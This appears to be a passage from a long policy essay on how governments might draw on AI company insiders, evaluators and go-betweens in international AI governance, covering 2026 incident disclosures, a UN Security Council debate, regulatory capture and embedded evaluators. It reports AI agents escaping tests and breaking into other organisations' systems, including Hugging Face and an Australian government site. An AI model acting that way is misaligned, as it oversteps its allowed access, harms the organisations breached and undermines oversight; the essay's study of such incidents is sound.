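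Finally, insiders know how much each safeguard would slow their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses control of its agents in ten tests a year. Recording and automatically checking every action would prevent six of these failures and slow the work by 1%, while having a person approve every action would prevent eight and slow it by 30%. A negotiator who knew only how many failures each safeguard prevents would demand human approval, and the developer would fight it. An engineer might suggest automatic checks everywhere and human approval only for the riskiest tests. Because the developer has a reason to exaggerate the 30%, negotiators would benefit from asking engineers at two rival developers the same question.

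### What the companies disclosed in summer 2026

Outsiders discovered only part of what went wrong that summer. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. But Hugging Face could see only an attack. Only OpenAI could explain that a test had gone wrong, and it also revealed that its agents had broken into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

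Another case seems to have come out only because OpenAI reported it. In June, one of its agents got into an Australian government website and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Hungarian news report *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (444, 2026) says OpenAI told the government months later, in a message to a general email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in September.

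Stanciuc (2026) writes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

These disclosures are good evidence that developers know things governments need to know, but they are a poor guide to how often AI systems escape. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that it would be naive to think governments have heard of every incident.

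Even a careful count of public reports could mislead. Suppose company A has twelve escapes a year, notices six and reports four, while company B has four escapes and reports them all. Both publish four reports and look equally safe. If company C has twelve escapes and reports none, it looks safest. Governments could partly correct for this by asking every developer the same questions, including how it looks for escapes and how many it believes it misses. Only people who work on the monitoring could give useful answers, and their figure for missed escapes would still be an estimate.

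The email to Australia also suggests that OpenAI had no named official to contact about an AI incident, or didn't know of one. A formal role for insiders would have to include contacts on both sides, and could start with just a list of telephone numbers.

### Executives, researchers, security staff and former employees

"Industry" is too broad a category for deciding whom to invite, because a chief executive and a security engineer at the same company know different things and have different reasons to speak.

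| | Know best | May say | Stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Plans, unreleased models and what the company can afford | A great deal, within limits set by lawyers and investors | Rules that suit their company |
| Safety researchers | Where tests mislead and which safeguards work | What their employer allows | More influence and resources for their work, and often a rise in the value of their shares |
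| Security staff | How an intrusion happened and how long it went unnoticed | Little until the company has repaired the weakness | Earlier warnings from other companies |
| Former employees | How the company made decisions, up to the day they left | More than current staff, though confidentiality agreements may bind them | A public reputation or a new job, and sometimes money from shares they kept |

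Chief executives are well placed to make promises because only they can commit a company, but they are less suited to explaining a failure. Sam Altman could tell reporters that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, but a government that wanted to prevent another breach would learn more from the people who reconstructed it. Security staff would therefore be most useful in the US-China incident channel, where someone has to judge quickly whether a strange message describes an accident.

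Safety researchers are best suited to helping governments design tests and inspections. Current employees may hold back criticism of their employer that former employees can voice. But former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, and someone who left a year ago may never have seen the kind of model that caused trouble this summer.

Outside evaluators with employee-like access combine some of these advantages, but they depend on the companies for that access. The mix of groups matters more than the choice of any one, because each can catch some of what the others leave out.

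### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI research may soon be largely automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

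The statement is a request to prepare. It does not ask any company to slow down now, and it sets no threshold for starting a slowdown. It also doesn't name a convener or ask for its signers to take part in any talks. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to a number of the signers for Nolan's article, many signers do not want a pause but want the option of slowing down later with a third party's support.

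The number of signers grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August, the latter according to Willison's weblog. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, signers on the first evening included 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google, including DeepMind (1.9%), using employee numbers from LinkedIn. Another 62 worked at Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. thezvi found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuously missing.

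The signers included many senior people, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his cofounders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. But they also included a recruiter, some sales staff and a content producer, so the 1,300 signatures can't all be counted as firsthand reports of dangerous models. About a quarter of the first signers, 267 of 1,134, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared for their careers, which would be a reason to let insiders give evidence in confidence.

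The signers also disagree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new tools will not become excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather the developers design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. A convener that invited one signer to speak for the rest would get a different proposal depending on which one it chose.

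Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, was glad the statement existed but thought it understated the danger. He objected most to its discussion of security measures and oversight, which he expects to be useless once AI systems improve themselves. thezvi replied that these measures are necessary even if they are not sufficient, and that blunter language would have attracted fewer signatures. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that the statement contains neither a specific form of intervention nor evidence of the risk that would convince lawmakers.

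Fist's second point is central to the case for insiders. A signature shows a government that someone is worried, but not what they know that worries them. A test log or an account of a failed safeguard would contain that knowledge, but an employee usually cannot publish either without the company's permission.

The statement's independence from the employers is also unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The companies' support makes cooperation easier, but it means the statement cannot show what employees would say if their employer disagreed.

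A week later, the American congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He went further than the signers by arguing for mandatory rules, and he cited the escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which the companies had disclosed, as a reason for them.

### The Security Council hears the executives

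Eight weeks later, some of the same people spoke at the UN. France, which held the presidency of the Security Council that month, convened a meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. Barrot, who chaired it, writes that he called in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic because of the summer's incidents. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Guterres and two academics as the expected speakers at the Council's debate on AI a year earlier.

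Four people briefed the Council this time: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives their main proposals:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements that promote systems that are safe by design.
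- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new threats.
- Amodei proposed the steps already described, from narrow promises to a global alert system for serious incidents, together with common tests for misuse and loss of control.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did, and wanted wider use of open-source AI.

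All four wanted incident reporting, although one of the companies had been the victim of another's models, so reporting is a promising subject for a first agreement. They would probably disagree about how much to report, because full records of an attack help defenders understand it but could also show criminals how to repeat it. Security staff from several companies should decide what to leave out, since a chief executive could hardly do so in a few minutes of speaking time.

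Bengio told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions", according to Stanciuc. He also rejected their argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. Altman's remarks partly support Bengio. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Altman told the Council that OpenAI had previously chosen to slow development because of safety concerns. One company's temporary slowdown does not prove that it could hold back for a year while its rivals continued. A negotiator should still treat "we cannot slow down" as a bargaining position to examine, and insiders from other companies could help.

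In their replies, the governments hardly addressed the technical proposals. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and concluded that countries should build their own expertise and share good practice instead of creating a global regulator. That reasoning could also support bringing in the people who do understand the technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

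Russia came closest to opposing a formal role for companies. Its representative said states should decide on controls nationally and international dialogue should be intergovernmental, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Non-voting advisers might be compatible with this position, since a government can put an engineer in its own delegation. But countries with no frontier developer would then have nobody comparable to bring.

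The meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. A briefing is also a poor way to get information from a company. The executives chose what to tell the Council, and ambassadors and ministers then mostly delivered their own statements. Albanese announced the Australian break-in on the same day, but to reporters in New York. In a process with formal advisers, Australia could have asked OpenAI's engineers in writing what the agent had been trying to do, and other governments could have read the answer.

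No Chinese developer was among the four speakers, although a source had told Reuters before the meeting that DeepSeek and Moonshot were invited to make statements (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*). The report adds that the heads of China's leading developers have rarely spoken in public about AI systems that deceive people or evade control. They may be less worried than the Americans, or less free to voice concern. A process that relied on American insiders would have much more evidence about failures at OpenAI than at DeepSeek, and Beijing could reasonably call that evidence one-sided. The process would also need Chinese engineers, and their government would have to let them speak.

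### How chemical companies helped to design inspections

Governments have used industry's knowledge in this way before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they finished negotiating in 1992, bans all chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into private factories. Inspectors need this access because companies use some of the same chemicals to make ordinary products. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas.

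The diplomats negotiating a chemical weapons ban in Geneva agreed that they wanted inspections, but they were less sure what an inspector could find out in a working factory, how long it would take, and how many trade secrets the visit would expose. Industry associations, including the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States, advised the diplomats over several years. In September 1989, Australia brought together officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries in Canberra, where the industry side publicly supported a ban.

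The most useful help came in trial inspections, which governments including the United States and the Soviet Union held at chemical plants on their own territory in the late 1980s. A company lent its site, and a team acting as inspectors toured it, read the records and tested the draft procedures, while the company's staff responded as they would in a real inspection. The governments then reported the results to negotiators in Geneva, who could compare experience from different kinds of factory before settling the text.

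An invented example shows why the inspectors needed people who knew how this kind of plant runs. An ink factory starts the year with 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol, buys 100 and ends with 15, so it has used 95. It has made 180 tonnes of ink, each needing half a tonne of the chemical, which accounts for 90 tonnes and leaves 5 missing. A diplomat might suspect a weapons programme, and a dishonest manager might call all 5 tonnes waste. A process engineer would know that such a plant normally loses about 2%, or roughly 2 tonnes, so the factory has to explain the other 3. Without knowing the normal loss rate, the inspectors would risk accusing honest companies or missing a diversion.

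The finished Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by danger and commercial use. Thiodiglycol is on the second. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than 1 tonne of it a year generally has to be declared, and one that handles more than 10 tonnes is open to routine inspection. For phosgene, which is on the third list and has much larger civilian uses, the corresponding thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes of production. Inspections can last up to 96 hours for chemicals on the second list and 24 hours for those on the third, unless both sides agree to extend them. These rules concentrate inspectors' time on the most worrying sites, and nobody could set the thresholds sensibly without knowing how much ordinary factories use.

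Industry's fear of losing trade secrets also influenced the text. The Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality. When one country accuses another and demands a special inspection, the inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit what inspectors learn from samples, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. Companies were only partly responsible for this compromise, called managed access, since Britain developed much of the method by practising inspections at its own military sites and governments also had their own chemists.

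Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention without giving companies a vote, and its inspectors work for an international organisation in The Hague. But industry's support later helped with ratification in the United States, where the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, a few days before it took effect. The association's motives were partly commercial, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it.

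Frontier AI developers would have more to lose from a limit on the pace of development than chemical companies had from a ban on poison gas. Chemical companies made their money from plastics, dyes and pesticides, so the ban meant little more for them than paperwork and inspections. A limit on AI development would restrict the main thing that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Their engineers' advice on how to check compliance with a limit may therefore be more trustworthy than the companies' advice on where to set it. AI also changes much faster than chemical plants do, so a checking procedure that worked in one trial might need another trial a year later.

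Trial inspections could start before any treaty exists. A visiting team might try to confirm what a data centre had been used for without taking away the model. MIRI research cited by thezvi suggests that if a developer reports enough detail about a computation, a checker can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers. The developer's engineers would look for every way to satisfy the visitors while hiding something, a role that chemical companies' staff could have recognised. The United States and China could each hold such trials at home and exchange the results, which would let them find out whether the method works without admitting each other's inspectors to their data centres.

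## The case for keeping AI companies at a distance

The companies that know most about frontier AI also have the most to lose from strict rules. A formal role in governance could help them weaken those rules or use them against smaller competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term "regulatory capture" only when a policy harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes bad rules that officials devised themselves and good rules that companies lobbied for. The term covers rules that are too weak, as well as strict rules that established firms welcome because they keep out new rivals, a case the economist George Stigler described in 1971.

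Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. Frontier AI meets all the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as encouraging capture: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

### How capture works

Officials depend on companies for facts, and a company can influence a rule without lying. Suppose negotiators want to limit how often AI agents escape from tests. Only the developers have figures, and one developer suggests counting escapes per million tasks. It had 10 escapes in 1 million tasks last year, so the negotiators set the limit at 10 per million. The next year it runs 10 million tasks, most of them trivial, and has 50 escapes. The company complies with the limit because its rate has fallen to 5 per million, even though the number of escapes has risen fivefold.

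The prospect of a future job can have a similar effect. An official who hopes to work for a frontier developer in two years has a reason not to offend it now, even if nobody mentions a job. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, give the example of Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who became a shareholder and adviser at Mistral. People also move from companies into government, and they may keep their shares, friends and old assumptions.

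Governments that distrust companies usually turn to universities, but companies fund many of the experts there. They sponsor doctoral programmes and employ professors in second jobs, and few other organisations have enough computing power for research on large models. Technology companies also sponsor the main academic conferences on the harms of algorithms. Birhane and colleagues presented their paper at one of these, so sponsorship doesn't silence every critic. But it may still lead a government to mistake the same view from a company, a professor and a newspaper for three independent opinions.

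Finally, companies can support rules that only large firms can afford. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million pays half. The certification schemes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed in summer 2026 would cover only the most powerful models, so most small firms would be exempt. But a start-up that built such a model would face the full cost, and Axios points out that the three large developers already employ the lawyers and security staff they would need.

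### Evidence of corporate influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing regulation, and less about strict rules that block start-ups. These are the experts' opinions, and the study interviewed no one from industry who might have disputed them.

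Birhane and colleagues tried to count the tactics. They defined 27 and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They had selected 25 of the articles for being about capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. All but 11 of the Reuters reports contained at least one tactic.

That high figure partly reflects a broad definition, which includes a company complaining about unfair rules or exaggerating what its product can do, whether or not any policy changes. Wei and colleagues would also require a harmful result. The tactics were also hard to identify. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected but in 3% of the Reuters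 reports. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry are more useful for a convener. In four of them, officials still owned part of a company while in office.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations on proposed AI rules. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, we would expect their comments to cite more sources. Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone let companies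 capture agencies.

This doesn't clear the companies, because they may leave the detailed arguments to trade associations, which usually speak for industry and cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints (papers that other researchers have not yet formally reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. Companies can also lobby in private, which leaves much less of a record. A convener would therefore do well to take their evidence in writing and publish it, so that rivals and academics can challenge it.

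Yoshua Bengio, one of AI companies' best-known critics, doubts that regulatory capture explains their calls for regulation. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, he argues that a voluntary slowdown would cost them enormous sums. That is a good argument about a slowdown but a weaker one about certification, which would cost large companies little and might protect them from new competitors.

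### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 the ITU, the UN's agency for communications technology, set up the AI for Good Global Commission, which gives company executives a much larger role than the Scientific Panel does. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, co-chair it. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) names Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy and Microsoft's Brad Smith as members, alongside the president of Estonia and officials from countries including Kazakhstan, Namibia and Nigeria. Benioff said the Commission would also include people who "represent communities".

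In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts objected to the apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation. They asked the ITU to let both groups participate independently in the Commission and to give them a regular way to contribute to its work. They also asked how the Commission would relate to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

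The AI for Good Global Commission says it brings together leaders from groups including civil society, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported that civil society and academic voices were missing from its more than 40 members. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told him that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI. A children's charity might learn of a dangerous chatbot from a parent long before the problem appeared in a company's statistics.

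The Commission can't write binding rules, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is a member. It is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust. Nothing it has done so far amounts to capture as Wei and colleagues define it, but it can influence what governments discuss. According to Benioff, the first meeting would focus on strengthening AI infrastructure, on uses such as health and education, and on trust and safety. Nvidia and Amazon sell AI infrastructure, so they stand to gain from that agenda.

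The Commission is also a poor way to learn how AI systems fail. The ITU gave the companies influence by seating their executives, but it did not get the knowledge that might have justified that influence, because the Commission has no obvious place for the engineers who know how a safeguard failed.

### Collin Burns and CAISI

The American government made the opposite mistake in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, the body that tests frontier models. He lost the job after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department said it decided to go in a different direction while he was still joining, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

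By then, Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the Post is right, the White House was probably less worried about capture than about a company it had quarrelled with. A rule that disqualified anyone who had worked in the industry would make such removals easier to defend.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and the director of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily. Fall's departure may have been unrelated to Burns, but CAISI had lost two directors in about three months, including one with inside experience at two frontier developers.

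A milder rule would have required Burns to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about his former employers. But CAISI tests the models of only a few companies, and Burns had worked for two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic. A director who stepped aside whenever either company came up would miss much of the work. The rule would suit a technical adviser better, since a colleague could take over the cases that posed a conflict.

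### The tobacco rule

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is probably the strictest rule against industry influence in any treaty. The convention took effect in 2005, and the article requires its 183 parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines based on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health. Under these guidelines, governments should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should also refuse the industry's money and its help in drafting policy, and keep its employees out of their delegations to treaty meetings.

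Under a similar rule for AI, Clark could not sit on the ITU's Commission, and the United States could not add an OpenAI engineer to its delegation.

AI companies resemble tobacco companies in some of their methods. Birhane and colleagues compare AI companies' funding of research and conferences with earlier funding by tobacco, oil and drug companies. Like cigarette makers, AI companies would lose money if governments restricted their main product. But they speak openly about its dangers, whereas tobacco companies spent decades denying that smoking caused cancer. This openness makes AI companies more useful as witnesses, but they still have an interest in mild rules.

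Cigarettes and AI are less alike as products. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, so health ministries want the market to shrink, whereas almost every government wants more AI, or at least more of its benefits. Scientists could also prove that smoking was deadly without the tobacco companies' help, by comparing smokers with non-smokers, but outsiders need a frontier developer's help to study its unreleased models.

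Even the tobacco guidelines call for governments to require information from the companies about their products and activities. This is sensible, because compulsory disclosure revealed more about cigarette makers than decades of voluntary statements had. American lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents, which showed how much they had known about the dangers they denied.

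The comparison with tobacco is strongest when negotiators discuss a limit on how fast AI may advance. A convener could apply something like the tobacco rule to those sessions and still let engineers advise on how to check compliance. But this would not remove national interests. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should treat state-owned cigarette makers like any others, but China's government can hardly keep its distance from the world's largest cigarette maker, which it owns. The American and Chinese governments could defend their own AI companies just as well without company employees present.

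### Obtaining knowledge without giving control

A convener can choose among several arrangements that are less strict than the tobacco rule, or combine them.

| Arrangement | How it limits company control | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Witness without a vote | Engineers answer questions, then leave before governments bargain | Anything nobody thinks to ask about |
| Disclosure and recusal | Advisers reveal their jobs and shares, and step aside when a decision affects them | Loyalties that have nothing to do with money |
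| Cooling-off period | People wait before moving between a company and the process | Recent knowledge |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report a danger without their employer's permission | Dangers that staff have not noticed |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders examine the evidence inside the company | Whatever the company puts off limits |

Witnesses are the easiest to arrange, and they work best when governments already know roughly what to ask. Disclosure is also easy, and the Scientific Panel already requires it, but a declaration helps little if nobody outside can read it. Public listings could now make recusal rarer. Anthropic has become the first AI lab to go public, as CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes, and many of its employees have become millionaires. Publicly traded shares are easy to value and sell, so a convener can reasonably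 ask an adviser to sell them.

Cooling-off periods should be longer for negotiators who leave government for AI developers than for engineers who leave developers to advise governments. A negotiator who joins a frontier developer may take a government's confidential positions with them, and a two-year wait before starting would not harm the talks. But making an engineer wait two years to advise a government would waste much of what the engineer knows. At the pace the Scientific Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete would double three to six times in that period.

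Whistleblower protection can help outsiders learn what a company would rather keep to itself. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids large frontier developers from punishing safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It does not cover reports to the UN or to an American ally. Members of an international process would need to extend the protection to reports made to its secretariat and let the secretariat receive them in confidence.

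Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, its other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

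### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic was the first to provide it, on 15 October, when it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic accepted in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares. The evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

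OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal, even within one company.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may criticise them publicly. |
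| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions. |
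| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests for six weeks | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

Apollo is also restricted in how it can use what it learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, but Apollo can't find a log that proves it. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't tell readers that the system was switched off.

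OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

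METR's assignment at OpenAI is much narrower than its role at Anthropic. It covers misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an inspector. thezvi adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

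Time also limits what outsiders can find. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports often contained errors or left out important details. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators described these problems themselves.

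Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't replace the examiner or end the visit, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it. METR's right to publish is still very valuable, because it lets a government in Nairobi read findings that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private. Governments negotiating a treaty would also need the right to see the redacted passages in confidence, and preferably they would choose and pay the evaluators themselves.

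### Should safety staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio urged safety-minded staff to distance themselves from the companies. He argued that safety work inside them is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier and described colleagues who did their own work as safely as they could because they thought nobody could stop the race. Bengio invited safety-minded employees to join groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

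Bengio concedes that employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, which is the main reason for some of them to stay. Once they leave, their knowledge soon goes out of date. If the most worried employees all left, governments would also have to rely on colleagues who were less inclined to look for problems or report them.

A worried employee who stays and says nothing is of no use to a negotiator. Some of what former staff know remains useful after they leave. Governments will still be able to learn something about how these companies make decisions from Coxon's account of resignation among his colleagues long after the current models are obsolete.

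Joe Benton found a way to keep some of the advantages of both access and independence. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would soon join METR. An evaluator with access to several companies can keep learning about new models without depending on any one company for a salary. A former employee may be too forgiving of old colleagues, so METR might want to send Benton to OpenAI rather than back to Anthropic. Few people can follow him, however, because METR has only six people inside Anthropic, while hundreds of Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

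## The case for experienced go-betweens

Engineers and evaluators can explain how AI systems fail, but a government may not believe what its rival's engineers report. A go-between's job is to get rivals to believe one another, at least on a few points. Go-betweens may be diplomats from a third country, retired officials or scientists who meet in private. Some have done this work for decades, while few AI researchers or company executives have tried it.

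### What a go-between does

A go-between's simplest task is carrying messages. Iran refused to negotiate directly with the United States after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in 1979. In late 1980 Algerian diplomats began carrying proposals between the two governments, and the last 52 hostages went home in January 1981.

The Algerians also gave the two sides a text that neither had to present as its own. Rivals often reject a proposal because of who wrote it, so the settlement took the form of declarations by the Algerian government, which Iran and the United States each accepted. A go-between could similarly draft a definition of an AI "incident", which Washington left out when it announced the alert channel with Beijing.

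Go-betweens can also test an offer that a government doesn't want to make openly. Suppose American officials wonder whether China would agree to exchange monthly lists of AI accidents. If they propose it officially and China refuses, critics at home will call them weak. A retired official can raise the idea over dinner as a personal thought, and if the Chinese guests dislike it, Washington hasn't officially proposed anything. According to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, officials sometimes ask participants in unofficial talks to float such a "trial balloon", then raise the idea themselves if it goes well. Founders Pledge advises donors and has helped fund several of these dialogues, so it has a reason to think well of them.

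A go-between's hardest task is vouching for facts, such as whether a government means to keep a promise. The go-between has to find out, and the other side has to believe the answer.

### How vouching can change a decision

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to share their records of serious AI accidents. In this invented example, a government gains 3 if both share, 2 if only the other does, 1 if neither does and 0 if it alone does. Each would like to share as long as the other does.

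If a government puts the chance that the other will share at p, it can expect 3p from sharing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from holding back. Sharing is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p is at least 1/2. If both governments start at 0.4, each expects 1.2 from sharing and 1.4 from holding back. Both therefore hold back and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shared.

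Now a go-between who knows both capitals assesses whether the other government will share. When that government is going to share, the go-between calls it trustworthy 90% of the time. When it isn't, the go-between wrongly calls it trustworthy 30% of the time. In 100 such cases, the government would share in 40, and the go-between would vouch for it in 36 of these. It would hold back in the other 60, and the go-between would wrongly vouch for it in 18. The go-between is therefore right in 36 of the 54 cases where it vouches, so its vouching raises the listener's belief that the government will share from 0.4 to 0.67. The listener now expects 2 from sharing and 1.67 from holding back, so it shares. If the go-between refuses to vouch, the listener's belief falls to about 0.09.

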